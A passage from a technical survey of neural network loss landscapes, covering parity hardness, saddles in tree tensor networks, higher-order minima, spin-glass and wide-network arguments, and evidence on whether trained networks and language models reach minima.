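The bound does not fully describe real training, because its model allows the errors in answers to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas stochastic gradient descent uses gradients from actual examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. Shoshani and Shamir cite work in which stochastic gradient descent learns any parity, but only with a network and starting weights contrived to carry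 out Gaussian elimination.

The bound also concerns only the worst parity for a given algorithm, so it doesn't explain why ordinary training fails on one particular parity, such as the product of all the inputs. Shoshani and Shamir prove a result for fixed parities, using ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights and Gaussian noise added at each step. For any fixed S, noisy gradient descent on a loss that rewards correlation with the labels needs a number of steps exponential in the size of S to make more than exponentially small progress.

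The starting weights can affect whether training succeeds. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network can learn parities on all but a few of the inputs if each starting weight is chosen at random from two opposite values. With Gaussian starting weights and limited precision, gradient descent on the correlation loss fails to learn such parities.

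### Tree tensor networks

These results don't show whether bad local minima contribute to the failure. ReLU networks can't be used to answer this question, because they have both bad local minima and targets that are hard to learn. Furman and colleagues answer it for tree tensor networks, where hard targets can exist without bad valleys.

A tree tensor network is a tree of nodes that multiply vectors. Each node receives vectors from its children or from the inputs and passes one vector to its parent. Its output is linear in each incoming vector when the others stay fixed, just as xy is linear in x for fixed y. The coefficients of these products are the trainable parameters. If every node has only one incoming vector, each node is a matrix and the model is a deep linear network.

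Such a network can compute logical formulas. Represent "false" by the vector (1, 0) and "true" by (0, 1). For incoming vectors (a₀, a₁) and (b₀, b₁), the following nodes compute AND and XOR ("exactly one is true"):

- AND: (a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, a₁b₁)
- XOR: (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀).

Joining nodes like these can produce any formula that uses each variable at most once. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) takes three nodes. A tree of d − 1 XOR nodes computes the parity of d inputs, and nodes can ignore inputs outside S. The class therefore contains every parity, so Kearns's lower bound applies to it.

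Furman and colleagues prove three results about the population squared loss, for every target that the network can represent exactly:

- Every local minimum that has minimum norm is a global minimum, with zero loss.
- At every critical point that isn't a global minimum, some connection between nodes uses fewer dimensions than it has available.
- From every point with positive loss, a continuous path leads to a strictly lower loss without ever going uphill.

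The proof checker Lean has verified the first two results. The Lean formalisation does not cover the result about paths, which Furman and colleagues describe as the absence of bad valleys. Theorems about wide networks reach a similar conclusion, but they require the network to have roughly as many neurons as there are training examples, whereas the networks here can be small.

### The minimum-norm condition

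A point has minimum norm if no other parameters compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. For example, if a function depends on two weights only through their product vw, the points (2, 2) and (4, 1) compute the same function. The point (2, 2) has minimum norm, with a sum of squares of 8, while (4, 1) doesn't because its sum is 17.

Gradient flow that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at minimum-norm points. Adding an L2 penalty makes any imbalance between neighbouring nodes shrink exponentially during training. But an ordinary random start isn't exactly minimum-norm, and without a penalty the imbalance remains.

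An example with one central node and three leaves shows that the condition is necessary. The target is a 3 × 3 × 3 table with the entry 1 at positions 000, 111 and 222 and 0 elsewhere. At the bad minimum, the network's output is correct except at position 222, where it is 0. The central node also has six coefficients equal to 1 that have no effect, because the leaves multiply them by zero. All three leaves have to change to produce the missing entry. If each changes by a small ε, the missing entry grows only like ε³, while the six coefficients produce errors of size ε elsewhere. The squares of these errors add about ε² to the loss, which is more than the missing entry's growth removes, so the loss rises. The penalty that turned the origin of (1 − uvw)² into a local minimum worked in the same way.

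The six coefficients can shrink to zero without changing the output, which lowers the sum of squares of all the parameters from 14 to 8. The network is then at a minimum-norm point from which the error can still decrease. If all four nodes change by a suitable amount t, the missing entry becomes t⁴ and nothing else changes, so half the summed squared error falls from ½ to ½(1 − t⁴)².

The general proof builds a path of this kind at every minimum-norm point with positive loss. It finds a connected group of nodes whose connections have unused dimensions and changes all the nodes at once. If the group has N nodes, the loss falls in proportion to tᴺ, so descent starts more slowly for larger groups.

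Furman and colleagues also point to counterexamples when assumptions other than minimum norm fail: when the network can't represent the target, when the loss isn't squared loss, and when the network's connections form a loop.

### A saddle that flattens as inputs are added

For parity, the number of nodes that must change together grows with the number of inputs. Take a balanced tree for the parity of all d inputs, and set every coefficient to ½. The network then gives "odd" and "even" the value ½ each, whatever the input. Furman and colleagues prove that this is a saddle point of order at least d/2. Within a small distance r of it, the loss can fall by at most

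C r^(d/2 + 1),

where C doesn't depend on r.

The exponent comes from the tree's structure. Each of the d/2 leaves reads two inputs, and with equal coefficients its output doesn't depend on them. Parity depends on every input, so the network can't begin to match it until every leaf has changed, and the root must change too. The improvement is therefore a product of at least d/2 + 1 small changes. With 32 inputs and r = 0.1, the improvement is at most C × 10⁻¹⁷. Furman and colleagues conjecture that the true exponent is d − 2, and have checked this numerically for 4 and 8 inputs.

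A one-dimensional model shows how much such flatness can slow descent. Suppose the loss falls like sᵏ along some path. Descent with very small steps then moves at speed ks^(k−1). To get from s = 0.1 to s = 1, it needs the following times:

| Power k | Time |
|---|---|
| 2 (strict saddle) | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 17 | 4 × 10¹² |

Furman and colleagues only sketch this connection to training. They don't prove that gradient descent comes near the parity saddle, how long it stays there, or whether the noise in stochastic gradient descent helps it leave. They also analyse the saddle only for a known parity, while Kearns's theorem concerns an unknown one and isn't about saddles. So they show that bad valleys aren't necessary for hardness, but they don't show that flat saddles cause it.

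The gradient calculation suggests how the two might fit together. If the part of the gradient that depends on S is negligible, descent behaves almost as if the target were the average over all parities. For nearly every input, that average assigns ½ to both "odd" and "even", which is the output at the saddle. Descent may therefore move toward the set of points with this output, although many of those points are not the saddle Furman and colleagues studied.

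*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, 2014) argued that saddles matter more than local minima. It argued that high-error plateaus surround many saddles, and that training slowed by one can look as if it had reached a local minimum. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calculates how long gradient flow takes to leave the flat saddle at the origin. The result covers deep networks with smooth activations that are zero at zero and have a positive slope there. The escape time grows either logarithmically or as a power law, depending on how many layers suppress the signal.

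### A chain of strict saddles

Saddles can cause exponential delays even when none of them is degenerate. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) construct a smooth function on which gradient descent passes close to d strict saddles before it reaches a minimum, taking longer to leave each saddle than the one before.

Near the first saddle, the function looks like −γx₁² + Lx₂², with L > γ > 0. Descent leaves along x₁ while x₂ shrinks towards zero. Descent can leave the next saddle only along x₂. Suppose L = 3γ and x₁ has to grow tenfold to leave the first saddle. With small steps, x₂ becomes 1,000 times smaller in that time. If x₂ started at the same size as x₁, it must now grow 10,000-fold to leave the second saddle, which takes four times as long. In general, the time grows by a factor of at least (L + γ)/γ from one saddle to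 the next. With the constants in the proof, this factor is about 3.7, and a function of 20 variables needs around 7 × 10¹⁰ steps.

A random start guarantees that plain gradient descent eventually avoids strict saddles, but not that it does so in a reasonable time. The slow-descent result holds with probability one for a start chosen uniformly from a cube, and Du and colleagues extend it to Gaussian starts with high probability. The minima that descent can reach all have the same value, so the slowness isn't caused by a bad minimum.

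Occasional random noise solves the problem by keeping x₂ from becoming too small. Every saddle then takes about the same time to leave, so the total time is polynomial in d. Noise does not solve the problem for parity, because Shoshani and Shamir's lower bound already allows for noise at every step.

### Using higher derivatives

An algorithm could try to escape degenerate saddles by looking at more derivatives. Anandkumar and Ge (2016), in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, call x a p-th order local minimum if, for all nearby y,

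f(y) ≥ f(x) − C‖y − x‖^(p+1)

for some constant C. A higher p allows less descent. For example, the origin is a second-order local minimum of y³ − 3x²y but not a third-order one, because the function equals −t³ at (0, −t). For x²y + y², the origin is a third-order local minimum but not a fourth-order one. Along the curve y = −x²/2, that function equals −x⁴/4.

Anandkumar and Ge give an algorithm that converges to a third-order local minimum and finds an approximate one in polynomial time. Where the curvature is small but the third derivatives are large, it tries random directions until one gives enough descent. They also prove that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard.

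Their proof adds ‖x‖⁶ to a polynomial q whose terms all have degree four. If q is never negative, the origin is the only fourth-order local minimum of the sum. If q is negative somewhere, the sum is negative at every fourth-order local minimum. Finding any fourth-order local minimum would therefore reveal whether q can be negative, which is NP-hard to decide. These functions are smooth and have a global minimum inside the unit ball, so the difficulty doesn't come from descent that continues forever, as it can for some of the quartics discussed earlier.

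This theorem concerns general functions, and Gaussian elimination still solves parity easily. But the parity saddle has order at least d/2, so with eight or more inputs it is a fourth-order local minimum. Even a method guaranteed to find a fourth-order local minimum could stop there, where the network still gives "odd" and "even" equal values.

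## Do trained networks end up in bad local minima?

The training objective of a ReLU network has bad local minima for almost any dataset, yet networks trained in the usual way often fit their data almost perfectly. Some theorists argue that these minima are nearly as good as the global minimum, that they take up very little of the parameter space, or that training never goes near them when the network is very wide. Each argument relies on assumptions that real networks don't meet. Experiments suggest that training avoids bad minima largely because of how the parameters are initialized and updated, and that large language model training may not end at a minimum at all.

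### The spin-glass argument

A spin glass is a disordered magnet, and models of its energy can have a huge number of local minima. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, turn the loss of a ReLU network into an energy of this kind. They write the network's output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the weights along it, provided that every neuron on the path is on. They then assume that:

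- each path has its own input value, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution
- each path is on with the same probability, independently of its input
- many weights are redundant, and the distinct ones occur about equally often across the paths
- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

Under these assumptions, the loss of a network with H layers of weights is a random polynomial in Λ variables on a sphere. Known results show that, for large Λ, nearly all local minima have values between −E₀Λ, the value of the global minimum, and −E∞Λ, where E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H). Critical points above this band are almost always saddles with many downhill directions.

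For H = 3, E₀ is about 1.657 and E∞ about 1.633. The average height over the sphere is zero, so even the shallowest minima in the band reach more than 98 per cent of the global minimum's depth. Their average number grows roughly like e^(0.013Λ), which is about half a million for Λ = 1,000. Descent would therefore stop at one of many good local minima. Choromanska and colleagues add that reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long and isn't worth doing, because the global minimum often overfits.

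"The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks" compares its spin-glass model with real networks, using 1,000 networks trained at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden neurons, on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The final losses became more alike as the width grew, as the model predicts. But these were rescaled test losses, so the experiment doesn't directly check whether the training losses lie in a narrow band. Some of the smaller networks ended at saddles, where the Hessian had some negative eigenvalues, though only around 1 per cent at most.

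Most criticism concerns the assumptions. Kawaguchi points out that the model gives each path its own independent input. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, each input feeds 10,000 paths, so the model replaces a single value with 10,000 independent ones. *Theory II* (2017) calls the assumptions "rather implausible", and *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) says that they do not hold. There is also evidence against the model's predictions. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), measured Hessians have several very large eigenvalues and many near zero, whereas a spin glass would give a smooth semicircular distribution.

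The counterexamples in earlier sections are a more basic problem for the spin-glass model. Yun and colleagues found bad minima at every width, and these can lie far above the global minimum. The spin-glass model has almost no minima that high. It may still describe the points that training usually reaches, but not the whole landscape.

### Minima that occupy little volume

Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially Vanishing Sub-Optimal Local Minima in Multilayer Neural Networks*, study the real network and ask how much of its weight space bad minima take up. Their network has one hidden layer of H leaky ReLU neurons and is trained with squared loss to separate two classes. Each of the n examples has d Gaussian inputs, and the labels can be arbitrary.

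They divide the space of hidden weights into regions, one for each activation pattern. Let eᵢ be the network's error on example i, xⱼᵢ the example's j-th input, and aₖᵢ the slope of neuron k's activation there. At a local minimum inside a region, the errors must satisfy

Σᵢ aₖᵢ xⱼᵢ eᵢ = 0

for every neuron k and every input j. That makes dH equations for n unknown errors. With 100 inputs, 20 neurons and 1,000 examples, there are 2,000 equations for 1,000 unknowns, so unless many equations are redundant, every error must be zero. A bad minimum needs this redundancy, which is exponentially unlikely for random weights and inputs.

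Soudry and Hoffer prove that the regions whose minima misclassify more than a fixed fraction of the examples have exponentially smaller total volume than the regions that contain a global minimum. They define a region's volume as the probability that random Gaussian hidden weights fall inside it.

We can't infer where descent goes from a ratio of volumes, because both volumes may be tiny. The proof guarantees only that the good regions have a volume of at least about e^(−2n log n), which for 1,000 examples is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰. Most random starts could therefore lie in regions with no minimum, so descent would have to cross other regions before it stopped. Soudry and Hoffer acknowledge that the bad minima might attract descent from exponentially large areas. They also leave out minima that lie exactly on a boundary between regions, although these seemed rare in their experiments.

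The theorem also applies only in the limit of large n. It requires more than (n log⁴n)/d hidden neurons but fewer than n. Taken literally for MNIST, which has 60,000 images with 784 inputs each, these conditions can't both be met, because they require more than 1.1 million neurons and fewer than 60,000.

Much smaller networks reached low training error in practice. Soudry and Hoffer trained networks with about as many weights as examples. One with only 16 hidden neurons separated two groups of CIFAR images with no training errors, and one with 105 neurons reached a training error of 0.1 per cent on ImageNet.

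### Very wide networks

Proofs for very wide networks follow the path of training itself, so they needn't rule out bad minima elsewhere. Let e be the vector of errors on the n examples. With squared loss and very small steps, the errors change according to

de/dt = −Ke,

where K is an n × n matrix known as the neural tangent kernel. Each entry of K is the inner product of the output's gradients on two examples. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above some λ > 0, the errors shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt). In a very wide network, many neurons share the work, so each has to move only slightly and K barely changes. Training then reaches zero loss close to where it started.

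A rough calculation shows how much width this takes. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of H ReLU neurons, inputs of length 1 and output weights fixed at ±1/√H. Each neuron moves up to about n/(λ√H) before the errors vanish, which can change K by about n times that distance. The argument works only if this change is smaller than λ, so H must be at least of order n⁴/λ⁴. Since λ can't exceed ½ here, 1,000 examples would need more than 10¹² neurons. A finer analysis can lower this figure, but Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, still call the widths in a 2019 proof by Simon Du and co-workers unrealistic. They also report that the theory's predictions about K held for some simple networks but not for practical ones, and that the predicted trend was reversed in ResNets, which add skip connections around their layers.

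Other proofs let the network's width go to infinity. *Mean Field Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows that any stationary point of the infinitely wide limit is a global minimum with zero loss, but assumes that training converges. Huang and colleagues note that such results give little guidance on how wide a finite network has to be.

Other theorems seem to contradict this. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2024) proves that, as the hidden layer gets wider, the probability that stochastic gradient descent ends strictly above the lowest possible loss tends to one. If each neuron has a 1/4 probability of starting inactive on all the data, as in the V-shaped example, the chance that at least one of 20 neurons does so is 99.7 per cent. Losing one neuron can keep a network from its exact optimum when no perfect fit exists, but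 the loss may be only slightly higher.

In deep networks, a whole layer can start inactive, which is more serious because it makes the network's output constant. This happens if every weight and bias leading from one hidden ReLU layer into the next is negative. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) uses this to bound the probability of reaching a global minimum when no exact fit exists. If all hidden layers have width l and each parameter is equally likely to start positive or negative, each hidden layer after the first has probability 2^(−l(l+1)) of starting inactive in this way. With two neurons per layer, that probability is 1/64, so a network with 45 hidden layers reaches the optimum at most half the time. With ten neurons per layer, it is about 10⁻³³, which is too small for the bound to matter at realistic depths.

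### Finding bad minima on purpose

Goldblum and colleagues looked for bad minima in deep ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear classifier, which reached a loss of 1.57. They then set the weights of a deep network so that it computed nearly the same function as the classifier, with every neuron active for every image, and trained it from there. They also tried initializing networks with unusually large biases.

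| Start | Loss before training | Loss after training | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.60 | 0.006 | 0.0007 |
| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.570 | 1.570 | 0.0156 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 | 0.0005 |
| Random biases between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 | 0.0000 |
| Random biases between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 | 0.0013 |

A network that gave every class a probability of one tenth would have a loss of log 10, or about 2.30. Two of the trained networks had a slightly higher loss. The eigenvalues are consistent with local minima but are too close to zero to prove it.

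The default run alone might have suggested that the landscape was benign, but the other starts show that it isn't. Many successful runs wouldn't prove a landscape benign either. If 1,000 independent random starts all succeed, the chance of failure is probably below 0.3 per cent, but only for starts chosen the same way. Nobody would normally use the starts that failed in the table.

Training can succeed even when a bad local minimum provably exists. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) proves that a two-layer ReLU network has a bad local minimum for every linearly separable dataset. At this minimum, all neurons are off on at least half the examples, and the network fits the rest well enough that they contribute no gradient. The paper also shows that, on one such dataset, stochastic gradient descent very probably gets stuck if the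 network is small but very probably reaches a global minimum if it is large.

Step size also affects which minima training can settle at. Goldblum and colleagues estimate the largest curvature at about 114,000 for the minimum copied from the linear classifier and 24 for the one reached from the default start. Plain gradient descent with step size η is stable only where the largest curvature is below 2/η, so it can settle at the first minimum only if η is below about 0.00002, but at the second if η is below 0.08. With η = 0.01, training that starts very close to the bad minimum would normally end somewhere else.

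Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, can also help. Goldblum and colleagues had to switch it off to get a poor result with the more moderate biases in the last row. They conclude that training works because practitioners have gradually tuned their initialisations and optimisers to avoid bad minima.

### Does training stop at a critical point?

The theorems about minima describe points where the gradient is zero, but large networks may never reach such a point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet101, a 101-layer image network, on ImageNet. The training loss levelled off, but its gradient stayed roughly the same size. With a constant step size of 0.01, training for 300 epochs (passes through the data) brought no clear progress after about 50, and smaller steps gave larger gradients. The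 same thing happened with Transformer-XL, a language model without ReLU's kinks, so kinks can't be the whole explanation. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the gradient did go to zero.

Zhang and colleagues use the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, whose largest curvature is 100, to illustrate what might be happening during network training. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent converges to a minimum. With a step size of 0.04, which is above the stability limit of 2/100, it keeps jumping between a few points, and the average loss settles even though the parameters never do.

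Gradient noise can also keep the loss above a minimum. In a direction with curvature λ, noise of variance σ² keeps the parameter moving from side to side. With a step size η small enough that ηλ is small, the loss stays about ησ²/4 above the valley floor, so the excess shrinks in proportion to the step size. Wen and Li (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that language-model training works this way on a large scale, in a loss landscape shaped like a steep-sided valley with a river along the bottom. With large steps, the parameters bounce between the sides while moving quickly downstream, and the loss drops sharply once the steps shrink. Their experiments cover models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. If they are right, a flat loss curve during training can hide steady progress and needn't indicate a bad minimum. The river valley is still a hypothesis,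 and *Through the River* (2025) also describes it as one.

Gradient size is a poor guide to whether a language model has reached a minimum, because most training runs record it only for the current batch. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows this batch gradient more than doubling in size near the end of a run with a 120-million-parameter model and 200 billion tokens (word fragments). Defazio traces the increase to weight decay. In many layers, weight decay pushes the ratio of gradient size to weight size towards √(2γ/η), where γ is the strength of the decay, so the ratio grows as the step size η shrinks. Adjusting the weight decay largely removed the increase and lowered the loss. Defazio adds that when a model sees each text only once, batch gradients shouldn't be expected to vanish even near a minimum, because the next word is never fully predictable.

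Curvature gives better evidence. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2026) estimates curvature from how far a model can move along its current update direction before the loss rises. It applies this method to saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The curvature fell early on, then rose through the rest of pre-training and through a second stage of 50 billion tokens. If the model had settled at one point, its curvature would have stayed constant. The measurement also shows that a small enough step would still have lowered the loss, at least on the data used to compute it.

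Directions of negative curvature, which no local minimum of a smooth loss can have, have also been measured during training. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports them in language-model pre-training. After the initial phase in which the step size increases, the strongest negative curvature is at most a tenth of the strongest positive curvature. *WinQ* (2026) studies quantisation-aware training, which prepares a model to run with low-precision weights. Here the weights did come close to a stationary point, but the Hessian had more than one negative eigenvalue, so the weights were near a saddle.

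None of this shows that language models reach nearly the lowest possible loss. An image classifier that makes no training errors is clearly close to the best possible result, but nobody knows the lowest loss that a language model's parameters could achieve. We therefore can't tell from a low final loss how much better another solution would be.

### Fitting the training data and predicting new data

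A global minimum of the training loss can still be a poor solution, because the aim is to do well on new examples. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, steered training towards such solutions. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels and gave every copy a random label. After training a network to fit these labels, they continued from the resulting weights with the original images and correct labels. They compared this with training from an ordinary random start, using four architectures and four datasets. For ResNet18, a smaller image network, on CIFAR-10, the average test accuracies over five runs were:

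| Training method | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With an L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and an L2 penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and flipped versions of the images. In every row, both starts reached at least 99.99 per cent training accuracy, so the gap in the first row does not appear in training accuracy. Liu and colleagues call these solutions global minima because they classify the training data perfectly. A proof that every local minimum is global would therefore not rule out the network with 56 per cent test accuracy.

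Plain gradient descent seems to have changed the weights only as much as necessary. From the random-label start, it moved them by about 0.2 times their final size, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. Penalties and augmentation change the objective, which can make the bad solution less favourable. But momentum closes almost the whole gap without changing the objective, so generalisation also depends on the path that training takes.

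Conversely, missing the global minimum may barely hurt performance on new data. When Choromanska and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, the correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500. They take this as a sign that finding the lowest training loss matters less in large networks. The correlation may have fallen partly because losses varied less among the larger networks, and small differences are harder to distinguish from chance.

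The distinction matters less when a model sees each example only once, as in much language-model training. The loss on each new batch is then measured on text the model hasn't trained on, so the average loss over new batches estimates the population objective. If training got stuck at a high value of that objective, the model would also predict new text of the same kind less well.
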